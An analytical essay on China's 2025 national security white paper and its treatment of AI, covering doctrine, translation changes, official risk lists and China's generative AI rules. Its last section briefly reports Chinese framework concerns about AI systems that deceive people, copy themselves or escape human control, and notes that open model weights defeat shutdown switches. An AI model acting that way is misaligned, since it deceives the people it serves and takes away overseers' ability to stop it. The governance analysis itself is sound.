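# China's 2025 White Paper "China's National Security in the New Era" and Its Treatment of AI

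## The white paper and China's holistic approach to national security

*China's National Security in the New Era* (新时代的中国国家安全) is a white paper that gives the Chinese government's official account of how China understands and manages its national security. The State Council Information Office, which publishes the government's white papers, released it on 12 May 2025. It has more than 20,000 Chinese characters and covers Party rule, Taiwan, grain stocks, the housing market, air quality, outer space and artificial intelligence (AI). Hope (2025), in *White Paper Offers Chinese Wisdom at the Crossroads of History*, counts 173 Chinese government white papers since 1991. National defence has been a regular subject since 1998, but this is the first white paper on national security as a whole.

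### Contents, readers and legal standing

The white paper has a preface, six chapters and a conclusion. The first chapter describes a turbulent world and attributes much of the turbulence to "certain countries", mostly meaning the United States. The second sets out the doctrine behind the document, Xi Jinping's holistic approach to national security (总体国家安全观). The third reports on work done under that doctrine, including work in "emerging fields" (新兴领域), the areas that new technology has opened. The fourth covers development and security, the fifth China's Global Security Initiative, and the sixth plans for institutions and laws. An annex lists the main national security laws of the Xi period. *China Issues a White Paper Concerning National Security* (Goto, 2025), a commentary for Japan's defence research institute, names sixteen of them, including the Cybersecurity Law and the Data Security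 Law but no law on AI.

The government wrote the white paper for foreign readers and for officials at home. According to Xinhua's *China releases white paper on national security* (2025), one aim was to improve the international community's understanding of China's security work. In *China Security and Risk Tracker*, a publication of the Berlin think tank MERICS, Legarda and Drinhausen (2025) read the paper as a favorable assessment of past work and a guide for Party cadres to what comes next.

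Foreign readers at first had only a short English abstract that does not mention AI (reproduced in Erickson, 2025, *New White Paper*). Hope suspected, though he called this speculation, that the Party preferred to be less explicit about some points abroad. The full English translation gives this some support. It omits the Chinese text's admissions that others still control some of China's key core technologies (一些关键核心技术仍受制于人) and that the economic recovery is not yet on firm ground. It goes straight to natural disasters and workplace accidents.

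The white paper does not have the force of law. The national legislature's standing committee passed the National Security Law, *中华人民共和国国家安全法* (2015), on 1 July 2015, and Xi promulgated it by presidential order. Its 84 articles assign tasks to state bodies and duties to citizens. A white paper goes through no such legislative procedure, creates no offences and gives ministries no powers. *Sources of instability* (von Sydow, 2025), a commentary from the Swedish National China Centre, describes Chinese white papers as communication tools with which the government signals priorities, legitimises its actions and codifies shifts in strategy. Hope cautions that they may not be authoritative policy documents.

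The white paper is also separate from China's national security strategy. Its last chapter names the National Security Strategy (2021–2025), which Goto traces to a Politburo meeting in November 2021. This contradicts Duchâtel (2025), who wrote in *Reading China's White Paper on National Security in the New Era*, the day after the white paper's release, that no official document had confirmed reports of a five-year strategy from 2021. The strategy's text remains secret, and such secrecy makes it harder to check Duchâtel's other suggestion, that the white paper might be the public counterpart of the next strategy.

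### What the doctrine consists of

Xi presented the holistic approach on 15 April 2014, at the first meeting of the Central Commission for National Security, a Party body that he chairs. The core of the approach is a formula that assigns roles to different kinds of security. In the white paper's version, the people's security is the aim (宗旨), political security the foundation (根本) and economic security the base (基础). Military, technological, cultural and social security are the guarantee (保障), and international security is the support (依托).

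The wording has changed a little since 2014. The fourth part of Xi's original formula, which *A Holistic View of National Security* gives in Chinese and English, listed only military, cultural and social security. Technology was added later and already appears in the five-year plan for 2021–2025. The Party made the doctrine part of its basic strategy at its October 2017 congress.

In the white paper, the core of "political security" is the security of state power and of the political system. For China, that means above all keeping the Communist Party in power and the socialist system in place, though an English reader may take the term to mean stable government of any kind. The white paper calls political security the "lifeline" of national security and says that without it, China would inevitably break apart and the people's long-term interests would go unprotected.

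*China's National Security in the New Era* reconciles an aim that concerns the people with a foundation that concerns the Party by describing the Party, the people and the country as "an inseparable whole". A 2022 Chinese commentary, translated by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the unity of political security, the people's security and the national interest as the essence of the doctrine. On this view the three cannot conflict, so neither text has a rule for resolving conflicts between them.

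Chapter two puts national security work under the Party's "absolute leadership." This leadership covers every part and stage of the work, and the Central Commission exists to exercise it.

### From eleven fields to twenty

The doctrine has always covered many fields, and the number has grown. In 2014 Xi spoke of political, military, economic, cultural, information, ecological, resource and nuclear security. The National Security Law of 2015 set tasks in eleven fields. A Party resolution of November 2021 listed sixteen, now including overseas interests, outer space, the deep sea, the polar regions and biology.

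The white paper lists twenty areas of security, including four that were not in the 2021 resolution: finance, food, AI and data. Legarda and Drinhausen identify the same four and say they were added since 2022. AI and data therefore joined the published list between the end of 2021 and May 2025, but it is unclear whether the white paper was the first text to include them.

The date matters less than it may seem, because the 2021 list ended with "among others" and researchers at a state-backed centre for the study of the doctrine were already writing that year about AI as a "new frontier" of security, alongside the deep sea and the polar regions. The white paper also leaves the list open, noting that its scope adjusts as the country develops.

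Legarda and Drinhausen explain that the framework requires officials to use all the tools they have to respond to existing threats in each listed field and to look for new ones.

### How an ordinary risk turns political

Two sentences in the white paper are important to how the doctrine works in practice. One, in chapter two, calls for officials to prevent "nonpolitical risks from evolving into political threats". The other, in chapter three, describes how China does this, by planning security in every other field from the standpoint of political security and promptly blocking the channels through which a risk in one field can spread to another. The Chinese text also includes a medical metaphor, "avoid cross-infection" (避免交叉感染), which the English translation omits.

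Suppose a popular chatbot mixes up two news stories and falsely tells users that a regional bank has frozen withdrawals. At this point the problem is technical, and an engineer can correct the answer in an afternoon.

But some users have posted screenshots, and depositors start moving their money. No bank keeps all its deposits in cash, so if enough people believe the rumour, the bank really does run short. The problem is now financial, and it involves a weakness the government acknowledges. The white paper twice mentions risks at small and medium-sized local financial institutions. Then several hundred depositors who cannot withdraw their savings gather in front of the city government, and posts accuse local leaders of protecting the bank's owners. The faulty answer has now led people to question whether they can trust the authorities, which is a political problem in the white paper's terms.

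An official who takes the two sentences seriously will act before the crowd gathers. Intervening is easiest near the start, when the chatbot's operator can block the topic and platforms can remove the screenshots. This is a political response to what still appears to be a software error. In this case it also does some good, because the rumour is false and believing it would have hurt the depositors.

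If the chatbot were right about the bank, the chain from its answer to a bank run to a protest would be the same, and so would the place to cut it. The two sentences do not distinguish a true report from a false one.

### Development and security together

The second idea, by contrast, is that officials should not sacrifice growth for security. The Party has included this idea in its economic planning since 2020. According to the commentary that CSIS translated, the Central Committee met that year and, for the first time, included the coordination of development and security in the guiding principles of a five-year plan, with a separate chapter on it.

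Chapter four of the white paper compares development and security to the wings of a bird or the wheels of a cart. It presents them as mutually reinforcing, since growth funds security and supplies the technology for it, while security protects what growth has produced and keeps conditions calm enough for more. The Chinese text calls a lack of development "the greatest insecurity" (不发展是最大的不安全), which the English version softens to "stagnation leads to insecurity".

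The formula does not settle how to trade development against security. It calls high-quality development the "primary task" and national security the "top priority", without ranking one above the other. When a rule would make a new technology safer but slow its development, officials must consider both effects, and the leadership decides how much weight each gets. The formula does discourage extremes. Under the paper's own terms, officials would have to justify a ban that stopped an industry from growing or a boom that the state could not supervise.

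### Is there a limit to the concept?

Critics argue that the doctrine defines security so broadly that everything is judged by its effect on the regime's survival. Von Sydow reads the paper as placing the Communist Party and the socialist system above all else. Legarda and Drinhausen write that political security ranks first and is "non-negotiable," and that China increasingly treats economic interests as security interests despite repeated promises of balance.

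Some of the evidence for this is weaker than it looks. Chapter three of the white paper reports 0.44 homicides per 100,000 people in 2024, nine major workplace accidents, cleaner air and a life expectancy of 79 years. Duchâtel remarks that such material risks stretching the concept of national security to its limits. But Chinese has one word, *anquan* (安全), for both safety and security, so a chapter that moves from workplace safety to national security is less strange in Chinese than in English. Including workplace safety in the white paper does not necessarily mean that the government treats it as a matter of regime survival.

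The sentence about planning every other field from the standpoint of political security is much better evidence, because it applies to all nineteen remaining fields, including food, finance and AI. The claim about national collapse strengthens this evidence. If the fall of the Party means the break-up of China, almost any precaution seems small compared with the loss it might prevent, even when the danger is remote.

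The white paper treats economic stagnation as a danger in its own right, so the critics overstate their case when they say it measures security only by regime survival. Still, Legarda and Drinhausen point out that growth matters to the leadership partly because it supports domestic stability, which means the concern about stagnation is partly a concern about regime survival.

The government anticipated the objection that its concept of security is too broad. *China's National Security in the New Era* says that comprehensive security pursues "neither over-securitization nor absolute security". An official who presented the paper to the press went further, saying that not every risk in every field counts as a national security risk and that China's approach has clear boundaries, unlike the US approach of sanctions and decoupling (Fan, 2025, *China releases first white paper on national security*,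 in the state-run Global Times).

The reply on absolute security is reasonable, because the doctrine's wording does not promise to remove all risk. The Chinese version of the preface calls the security that China seeks "relative" (相对的), which the English version translates as "dynamic". An older official primer, *国家安全知识 100 题* (2019), from the justice department of Henan province, similarly defines national security as a condition in which the state's major interests are relatively free from danger.

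The denial of over-securitization (安全泛化) is less convincing because it addresses a different criticism. The official's examples are American trade measures, and the English version of chapter four refers to "over-securitization of economic issues" where the Chinese does not mention economic issues. Beijing objects to states using security to justify restricting commerce with other states, while the critics are worried about power inside China. A government could stop abusing export controls without giving up any of its domestic power.

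The white paper also does not specify where the clear boundaries lie. The closest it comes to a test is an instruction in chapter two to prioritize systemic risks that could delay or derail "national rejuvenation", the Party's term for China's return to greatness. This ranks risks but excludes none, since the same sentence requires officials to manage them all. The instruction to stop ordinary risks before they turn political works against the ranking, because it directs attention to problems that are still small.

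Law could supply the missing limit, and the white paper promises that security work will follow it. It cites the revised Counter-Espionage Law as clarifying the line between legal and illegal conduct. But the security reviews it describes for data and foreign investment cover any activity that affects "or may affect" national security, so their scope again depends on an undefined term. The Tribune's *China's new national security, White paper reveals paranoia* objects that Beijing uses such laws to control the population, and calls this rule by law rather than the rule of law. The official's assurance that some risks fall outside national security may well be sincere, but the white paper gives a bank, an AI company or a local official no way to work out which ones.

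## What the white paper says about AI, and what it leaves out

The white paper has no chapter or section on artificial intelligence. Five of its six chapters mention AI, usually in passages of a sentence or two. The Chinese and English versions differ in several of these passages.

### The passages in order

*China's National Security in the New Era* discusses AI in chapter one, as part of a survey of global dangers. It calls the new technological revolution a "double-edged sword" (双刃剑) and lists AI as the first of three examples, before quantum technology and biotechnology. According to the paper, these technologies help people understand and change the world but also bring risks that are hard to foresee (难以预知). It says these risks affect security and social stability in every country and may reshape the global security order. The Global AI Governance Initiative, China's October 2023 statement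 of principles, had already used 难以预知 to describe the risks of AI.

Chapter two only lists AI as one of twenty fields of security. AI is nineteenth, just before data, and has its own entry even though science and technology is also listed.

In chapter three, AI first appears under technological self-reliance. China plans to pursue this through a "new whole-nation system" (新型举国体制), in which the state directs money, laboratories and companies towards chosen technologies. For high-end chips, basic materials, industrial software and crop seeds, the Chinese text uses a military verb for storming a fortified position (攻坚). For AI and quantum information, the term is "forward-looking deployment" (前瞻部署). So China is trying to catch up in chips, but wants to move early in AI.

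The two goals are hard to separate in practice, because advanced AI runs on advanced chips. Xi linked them at a Politburo study session on AI on 25 April 2025, where he called for self-reliance in advanced chips and foundational software, according to *AI Safety in China*, the newsletter of the Beijing organisation Concordia AI. The white paper's examples of success are a series of quantum computing prototypes, a lunar probe and an ocean drilling ship. It names no AI model, although the Chinese company DeepSeek had recently had great success with its models.

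Later in the same chapter, the white paper describes emerging fields as a "new frontier" (新疆域) of national security and warns that innovation and security governance are out of balance. It then covers AI regulation in one sentence, which says that China is building a system to supervise and assess AI *anquan* and is improving protections that cover people, technology, physical facilities and management. That sentence names no law, agency or test, while the one before it, on data, cites the Data Security Law and lists six mechanisms, from classification to export controls.

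Chapter four repeats the double-edged sword image and promises to speed up legislation on AI, biotechnology and autonomous driving, but this does not mean that a general AI law was close. *AI Safety in China* notes that the State Council's 2023 and 2024 legislative plans had announced a draft AI Law, while the 2025 plan, published the same month as the white paper, mentioned only advancing legislative work for AI's healthy development. The legal scholar Zhang Linghan argues that the government has changed its approach and will start with smaller, faster rules, which would make the 2025 plan consistent with the white paper.

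The same chapter calls for officials to properly handle the relationships between technology and employment (技术和就业), capital and labour, and fairness and efficiency. This is the closest the white paper comes to a concrete social harm from AI, but it does not mention layoffs and offers only better ways of coordinating interests. The preceding sentence in the white paper is about balancing industrial growth with social stability, which suggests the government is worried about unrest as well as lost wages.

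The remaining mentions are in chapter five and concern diplomacy.

### A danger, an asset and a goal

AI has three roles in these passages. It is a source of danger in chapters one and four, and a capability to acquire in the passage on self-reliance. In the passage on emerging fields, it can also be something to protect, because the Chinese phrase for AI security (人工智能安全) covers both the security of AI systems and security against them.

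Suppose a hospital uses an AI model to read lung scans. An intruder could tamper with the model, so the hospital has to protect it. The model could also miss tumours without any tampering, so the hospital has to protect patients from its errors. And if the model runs on imported chips, a foreign government could cut off the supply. All three problems fit under the white paper's idea of AI security, but tampering calls for access controls, missed tumours for clinical testing, and a supply cutoff for a domestic chip industry.

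The remedies can also conflict. If the hospital switches to a weaker domestic chip, it may have to use a smaller model that misses more tumours. The white paper does not rank the three roles, so it offers no guidance on whether the hospital should switch.

Chapter six may add a fourth role for AI, because it calls for the security system to apply more new technology in its own work. AI is an obvious candidate, but the chapter doesn't mention it.

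### What changes in English

The table compares wording in the Chinese text with the official English version.

| Passage | Chinese | Literal meaning | Official English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chapter one, benefits of new technology | 赋能 | empower | "unprecedented capabilities" |
| Chapter one, global security | 将重塑 | will reshape | "even reshaping" |
| Chapter one, China's own risks | 一些关键核心技术仍受制于人 | others still control some key core technologies | left out |
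| Chapter three, self-reliance | "卡脖子"技术 | chokehold technologies | "critical technologies" |
| Chapter three, emerging fields | 逐步实现 | gradually achieve | "enable" |
| Chapter three, AI regulation | 构建 | build | "has established" |
| Chapter three, AI regulation | 人工智能安全 | AI *anquan* | "AI safety and security" |

The most important changes in the English version concern dependence on foreign technology. The Chinese version puts this dependence first in a list of China's domestic risks, so the later passage on self-reliance reads as a response to a weakness. The English version omits the admission, and its readers may take self-reliance for simple ambition.

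The English version translates 卡脖子 (literally "to grab by the neck") as "critical", which has a similar effect. A chokehold technology is one that a foreign supplier can withhold, while a critical technology is important but may be entirely under Chinese control. The English version keeps chapter four's complaint that certain countries wage "technology wars" against China, so foreign readers learn that China objects to the restrictions, but not that some of them are harming it.

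The translators also made China's AI regulation sound more finished than it does in Chinese. They rendered 构建 in the AI sentence as "has established". That reading is possible, because Chinese verbs have no tense and the chapter reports on past work, but "is building" fits better. A few pages earlier, they translated the same verb as "has been building" in a passage on monitoring technology risks. The Chinese text also uses a different verb, 建立 (to establish), for the data mechanisms, which already existed in law. Omitting "gradually" before the promise of agile governance and tiered management also makes the regulation sound more finished, though to a lesser degree.

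*Anquan* is harder to translate, because any English version has to add something. The translators chose "safety and security" for AI and made similar choices for nuclear energy and biology, but used "security" alone for networks and data. An English-speaking AI researcher may read "safety" as a promise to prevent accidents, perhaps even to keep advanced systems under human control. The Chinese phrase could mean that, but it could also mean censoring chatbots or keeping hackers out of a data centre.

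In the English translation, the changes to chapter one's general description of technology matter less. "Reshaping" presents a prediction as something already happening, and "unprecedented" makes the benefits sound larger than they do in the Chinese. Neither change makes China look stronger, so a plan to flatter the country can't explain every difference. The omission of the clause about dependence is the most likely to be deliberate, because that admission is in plain Chinese and easy to translate, whereas a translator might reasonably avoid a colloquial phrase about necks.

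### Is AI "central"?

Trivium, a consultancy that follows Chinese policy, said in a headline that the white paper makes AI "central". The Chinese text uses 人工智能 (artificial intelligence) ten times in about 22,000 characters: once each in chapters one, two and four, three times in chapter three, and four times in chapter five. Chapter six, on future institutions and laws, does not use the term.

Word counts are a poor measure of importance in the white paper. It mentions AI ten times, while "political security" (政治安全), the foundation of the whole doctrine, appears only seven times in the body of the text. How the white paper uses each term is more informative. It ties the country's survival to political security but makes no comparable claim about AI. Four of the ten mentions of AI are about diplomacy, and one is an entry in a list.

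The white paper partly supports Trivium's view. Chapter four describes new technologies and business models as the "critical frontier" for balancing development and security, and AI comes first whenever the paper gives examples of such technologies. But the paper has only one sentence on domestic AI regulation, so "central" is too strong.

### Risks without names

Concordia AI gives a more cautious reading in its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*. It sees the white paper as further evidence that AI risks are entering China's national security planning, but points out that the paper names no specific type of AI risk. Concordia AI also finds it interesting that the paper mentions risks from both AI and biotechnology without exploring how the two might combine.

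In the Chinese text, AI and biotechnology appear together in chapters one and four, but only as adjacent items in a list. In chapter three, the paragraph on biosecurity directly follows the one on AI but does not refer to it. The white paper contains nothing on deepfakes, AI-assisted cyberattacks, faulty medical advice or loss of human control.

The white paper is more specific about finance than about AI. It names local government debt, property and small banks as sources of financial risk, so having to cover twenty fields does not by itself explain the lack of detail on AI. Officials also already knew of some AI risks. Seventeen days before the white paper came out, China's standards body had issued a final standard on generative AI that lists 31 of them.

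Government researchers also knew about the link between AI and biology. On 31 March 2025, researchers at a think tank under the Ministry of Science and Technology published an article, summarised in *AI Safety in China*, warning that people could misuse AI protein design to create toxins or bioweapons, and use AI models to optimise the spread of a pathogen. They recommended listing dual-use technologies, which have both civilian and military uses, and registering the institutions that work on them. The white paper doesn't include these warnings or recommendations.

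One possible reason for the omission is that general language leaves the government free to decide later what counts as an AI risk. Another is that the ministries had not agreed on a list of risks. The white paper does not show which explanation is right.

### Lu Chuanying's case for existential risk

Some Chinese writers had already been more specific. On 5 February 2025 Lu Chuanying, an international relations scholar at Tongji University, published an essay in *People's Tribune*, a journal run by the Party newspaper *People's Daily*. According to *AI Safety in China*, he divided AI's national security risks into defects in the technology, misuse or irresponsible deployment, and society's inability to respond. His examples included automated cyberattacks and opaque AI systems in nuclear command and control.

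Lu argued that national security agendas must include irreversible harm to society and existential risk, the danger that AI could destroy humanity or its long-term future. He suggested that China create an institution to coordinate safety work among government, industry and researchers, and mentioned the US AI Safety Institute as a possible model. In a talk at Alibaba that April, he called existential risk more critical than national and military security risks.

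Lu's proposal fits the official doctrine quite well, so an official who accepted his premise could act on it without a new doctrine. The white paper defines comprehensive security as safeguarding the country's "survival and sustainable development", and it gives priority to systemic risks that could derail national rejuvenation, which would include a disaster that killed everyone.

Officials have to decide how likely such a disaster is, which is difficult because the doctrine gives them no method for weighing a remote catastrophe against bank failures or protests that they see every year. The national security label can bring money and attention, but it can also bring secrecy, which would make it harder to share test results with foreign laboratories. Lu did not think this ruled out cooperation. He told Alibaba that China and the United States both worry about losing control of AI and want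 to keep advanced systems away from irresponsible actors.

Lu is a scholar, and publication in a Party journal does not make his view government policy. The white paper came out three months after his essay and does not mention existential risk.

### From Chen Yixin's first essay to his six risks

Chen Yixin heads the Ministry of State Security (MSS), China's civilian intelligence and security service. On 15 April 2025, less than a month before the white paper, he published a long essay on national security in *Qiushi*, the Party's main theoretical journal. AI was the only technology he named in his paragraph on technological change. *AI Safety in China* reports that he described its growth as "explosive", accused advanced countries of maliciously blocking those trying to catch up, and warned that new technologies could reshape civilisation, global power and how societies are governed.

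Chen also wanted technology to be "safe/secure, reliable, and controllable". Concordia AI reads this slogan as a sign of concern about losing control of AI. That is possible, but the evidence is weak. The white paper uses the same word for "controllable" (可控) about industrial supply chains, where it means that China, rather than a foreign supplier, has control. Chen's first essay was broader and more urgent than the white paper, but hardly more specific.

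The State Council Information Office, which published the May white paper, released another on arms control in November 2025. It connects AI with dual-use chemicals, which have both peaceful and weapons uses. This danger is more specific than any in the May paper. The November paper does not make the connection between AI and biotechnology that Concordia AI found missing.

Chen gave a full list on 13 September 2026, in a magazine of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. A summary on the Chinese finance site JRJ sets out his six risks:

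1. **Political security.** Hostile forces use deepfakes, generated text and automated accounts to spread political rumours and stir up conflict cheaply. Chen calls this a direct threat to China's political system and ideology.
2. **Cyberattacks.** AI finds software flaws and helps attackers exploit them faster and with less skill. Chen cites two American models, Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber, as signs of a new stage.
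3. **Espionage and leaks.** Foreign agencies use AI to collect and analyse data, while Chinese users enter sensitive information into foreign products. Chen also warns about flaws in "lobster" (龙虾) and other open-source AI agents, which became popular in early 2026.
4. **Unequal technological development.** Certain countries use export restrictions, industry standards and closed software to keep others behind.
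5. **Social governance.** Opaque algorithms and poisoned training data can worsen prejudice, automated decisions make it unclear who is responsible, and the law lags behind.
6. **Warfare.** AI helps armies find targets and make decisions. Chen's example is the conflict between the United States, Israel and Iran.

Only the first risk is directly about political control. Most examples of the fifth concern the technology itself, though the risk may sound political. They include systems that nobody can explain or that have learned from corrupted data. The flaws in AI agents, listed under the third heading, are also problems with the technology. With cyberattacks, spying and warfare, the danger is that AI works well for an opponent. The fourth risk is that foreign restrictions on the technology leave China with too little AI.

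None of the six is loss of human control over AI. Halter (2026), in *La grande peur de Xi face à l'IA*, a commentary published with a French translation of Chen's essay, concludes that the Party worries most that AI could weaken its political control. The order of the list and Chen's language about ideology support this. But Chen runs a ministry responsible for counterintelligence and political security, so he would probably start with political security whatever his colleagues thought.

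Xi had raised the missing risk two months earlier. Opening the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, he called for AI to always remain under human control (始终处于人类控制之下), Xinhua reported. Halter notes that Chen borrowed language from that speech, which makes it more striking that his list omits this risk. This difference also makes one minister's priorities a poor guide to the whole leadership's.

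The English version of the white paper said that China "has established" a regulatory system for AI, but sixteen months later Chen described much of the work as unfinished. In *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security* (Cowhig, 2026), an English translation of his essay, he wants to "accelerate the establishment" of a system for controlling AI security risks. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) adds that he asked for a supervision platform to give early warnings and for faster work on specific AI laws. His system may be broader than the one in the white paper.

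By the end of 2026, Chinese state media were discussing AI risks in more detail. Zhang Hongshi, who heads the Guangxi Academy of Social Sciences, wrote in the *People's Daily* on 1 December about models that make things up, abuse of data, deepfakes and systems that get out of control. He wanted developers and operators to manage these risks from the collection of training data until a model is retired, with closer monitoring and people ready to step in for high-risk systems.

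## How the paper relates to China's domestic AI security rules

The white paper's sentence on AI regulation can mean either that China has a "regulatory and assessment system" or that it is still building one. Both were partly true in May 2025. Companies had to test a chatbot for a long list of harmful or forbidden outputs and register it with the authorities before offering it to the Chinese public. But China had no AI law. These duties came from regulators' measures and technical standards, and the tests left out the most extreme risks.

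### Promises before the white paper

The Party had asked for such a system ten months earlier, at the July 2024 Third Plenum, a Central Committee meeting that set China's reform agenda. The plenum called for "instituting oversight systems to ensure AI safety", in AI Safety in China's translation. The phrase appears in a passage on public safety, near food, medicines and biosecurity, and does not specify who would oversee what.

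The Politburo was more precise on 25 April 2025, at its first study session on AI since 2018. The official summary called for "systems for technology monitoring, early risk warning and emergency response". According to AI Safety in China, this is one of the most specific discussions of AI safety mechanisms in any high-level Chinese document so far. The government also spoke of "unprecedented risks and challenges" from AI for the first time.

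*China's National Security in the New Era*, published the following month, is vaguer on AI. It lists monitoring, early warning and emergency response among the mechanisms for data, and elsewhere promises something similar for technology risks in general. Its sentence on AI mentions only supervision and assessment, which is closer to the 2024 wording. The drafters may simply have finished that passage before the Politburo met.

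### One company launches a chatbot

China's generative AI measures cover services offered to the public. A Shanghai company that has built a homework chatbot for schoolchildren can let its own staff try it with few formalities, but it must follow the measures once it opens the chatbot to the public. The measures took effect on 15 August 2023, after heavy revision, and build on existing laws, according to DigiChina's *Analyzing an Expert Proposal for China's Artificial Intelligence Law* (2023). So the company also has to follow the general laws on networks, data and personal information.

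Under the measures, a provider whose service can shape public opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and register its algorithm. Regulators read this phrase broadly, and public chatbots, even homework helpers, generally go through the process.

Three national standards, released on 25 April 2025, tell the company what to look for. The first sets basic security requirements, the second covers training data, and the third covers data annotation, the work of labelling and rating examples from which a model learns. AI Safety in China reports that the basic requirements sort 31 risks into five categories:

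- **Violations of core socialist values**, the Party's official list of public values. An answer that encourages separatism would belong here.
- **Discrimination**, such as a hint that girls are worse at mathematics.
- **Commercial misconduct**, such as revealing another firm's trade secrets.
- **Infringement of people's rights and interests**, such as giving out a pupil's home address.
- **Risks specific to a field**, such as unreliable answers in a service where accuracy matters a great deal.

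The company must address these risks by filtering the training data, fine-tuning the model on examples of good and bad answers, monitoring what users type, and filtering the model's output. If the chatbot works in several languages, the company must test it in each one.

For fine-tuning, the annotation standard requires a company to have at least 200 security examples for each of 31 risks, and security examples must make up at least 3 percent of all its annotations. The first rule adds up to 6,200 examples, so the 3 percent rule matters only for developers with more than about 207,000 annotations, assuming the same examples count towards both rules. The draft a year earlier set the share at 30 percent, so a developer with a million annotations now needs 30,000 security examples instead of 300,000.

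The rules also set pass marks for the finished chatbot. Under a February 2024 technical document, an early step towards the first standard, testers draw at least 1,000 questions from a bank of 2,000 or more, and at least 90 percent of the answers must be acceptable. The chatbot must refuse at least 95 percent of the questions it should refuse, but no more than 5 percent of those it should answer. Without the limit on refusals, a cautious company could pass the political tests with a chatbot that refuses to discuss Chinese history at all, even to help with homework. The limit is probably the closest the rules come to a measurable version of the white paper's balance between development and security.

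The three standards, which took effect in November 2025 as a guide to self-assessment, are officially only "recommended". But a company has to submit its keyword lists and test questions when it registers, so AI Safety in China describes the standards as de facto requirements. Registrations continued in 2026. Headlines at the business news outlet Yicai (2026) report new batches of registered generative AI services in Shanghai: three on 1 June, two in mid-July, sixteen in late July and seventeen in September. The mid-July batch included Apple Intelligence, so foreign brands go through the process too.

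Since 1 September 2025 the company has also had to label what its chatbot produces. It must add a visible label and a hidden one in the file's metadata, which lets platforms check where an uploaded picture came from. Sheehan and Singer (2025) confirm in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* that labelling standards were in force by that October.

If something goes wrong after the launch, the company can follow guidelines that TC260, China's main standards body for AI security, issued on 22 September 2025. *AI Safety in China #23* explains that these cover harmful content, data incidents and cyberattacks, and grade incidents on four levels by the importance of the service or data, the business loss and the harm to society. A mass leak of pupils' sensitive personal data would be level two. Level one includes large-scale AI misinformation that threatens national security. The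 company would have to decide which level applies, contain the problem by suspending or retraining the chatbot, and report significant incidents to regulators.

### Categories, tiers and speed

For emerging fields as a whole, the white paper promises "agile governance, tiered and categorized management, and prompt and effective responses". The homework company's experience fits some of these phrases better than others.

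By May 2025, the rules sorted AI into categories. They treat public services differently from internal tools, and exempt scientific research and the open-source release of models, according to an article in *Science* by leading Chinese legal and industry experts, summarised in *AI Safety in China #23*. The rules did much less to sort AI into tiers. A homework helper and a powerful general model with extensive knowledge of biology both face the same list of 31 risks. Severity levels for AI incidents came four months after the white paper, which suggests its Chinese text was accurate in saying that China would achieve all this "gradually".

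"Agile governance" describes the standards fairly well. The final version adds sections on synthetic training data and on models that run on a user's own device, and cuts the draft's annotation requirement by nine tenths. A legislature would have taken longer to make these changes. The drawback is that a company's most detailed obligations are in formally voluntary documents that it can't safely ignore.

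Responding promptly, as promised, requires more than guidelines for companies. On 31 July 2026, Jiang Yi, spokesman for the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's economic planning agency, still spoke of the need to "establish and improve" (建立健全) AI monitoring, risk warning and emergency response, the three mechanisms the Politburo had named fifteen months earlier. The technology site IT Home reported his remarks in *国家发改委：将加快《人工智能法》立法进程* (2026). In September, Chen Yixin called for a risk control system.

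### Did the white paper change any rule?

The dates give no sign that it did.

| Document | Date | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Generative AI measures | in effect 15 August 2023 | binding |
| Labelling measures | issued March 2025 | binding |
| Three national standards | 25 April 2025 | recommended, but required in practice |
| White paper | 12 May 2025 | none |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 | September 2025 | none |
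| Emergency response guidelines | 22 September 2025 | guidance |
| Revised Cybersecurity Law | 28 October 2025 | binding, but adds no duties for AI developers |

Every requirement the company had to meet before its launch was already in force or in preparation when the white paper appeared. The national standards came out on the same day as the Politburo session, after a year of public drafts, so that session can't have prompted them either.

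The later documents have other known origins. *AI Safety in China #23* connects the emergency guidelines with Xi's call in April. Framework 2.0 updates a version from September 2024, whose drafters said they were implementing the Global AI Governance Initiative. The white paper and the revised Cybersecurity Law use similar words about assessing and supervising AI, but the Party was using such words before either document appeared. The white paper may have helped spread the message among officials, but there is no evidence that it caused a particular rule.

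As Goto found, the white paper's annex lists no law on AI. *A Roadmap of China's National Security Laws* (Sussman, 2025), an essay for the data company WireScreen, covers the same laws and also describes none on AI, though food, nuclear safety and biosecurity each have one. The homework company still has to obey several of the listed laws, because a chatbot that stores pupils' names handles data even if the laws don't mention chatbots.

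On 28 October 2025, five months after the white paper, China revised one of these laws, the Cybersecurity Law, for the first time since it took effect in 2017. The revision added Article 20, which directs the state to support AI research and the supply of data and computing power, improve ethical guidelines, and strengthen risk monitoring, assessment and oversight. It also encourages the use of AI in cybersecurity. The article is in a chapter on support and promotion. *AI Safety in China #23* concludes that it creates no new binding obligations for developers and does not address specific dangers such as AI-assisted hacking.

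### Loss of control in a voluntary framework

The AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which is not binding, contains the most serious Chinese discussion of extreme AI risks from this period. TC260 and China's computer emergency response centre released it in September 2025 under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration. Universities, laboratories and companies, including Alibaba and Huawei, contributed to it. The framework pairs nearly thirty risks with technical countermeasures.

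An appendix on trustworthy AI puts human control first. Sheehan and Singer quote it as saying that developers should build in control at critical stages so that "humans retain the final decision-making authority". For extreme situations, the framework suggests circuit breakers and "one-click control", which would let an operator stop a system at once. It also warns that terrorists could use AI to learn about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and advises developers to keep sensitive data on these subjects out of training. Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, considers the attention to such extreme risks one of the most important changes from the first version.

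This is far more concrete than the white paper's mention of risks that are hard to foresee, and it also covers dangers that the national standards omit. A preparatory document for the first standard had referred to AI systems that deceive people, copy themselves or help to make malware and biological or chemical weapons. According to AI Safety in China, the drafters removed the reference before they published the draft standard and did not restore it later. So the homework company has to check its chatbot for discrimination but not for attempts to copy itself. That seems reasonable for a homework helper, but the same list is much less adequate for a company training one of the world's most capable models.

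The proposed countermeasures also have a weakness. A circuit breaker works on a system that its developer runs, but many of China's best models are open, meaning anyone can download their weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Once thousands of people have copies, no single switch can stop every copy. The framework recognises that criminals could misuse open models, but Sheehan and Singer find its answer unsatisfying because it only asks for stronger assessment of how flaws spread from these models.

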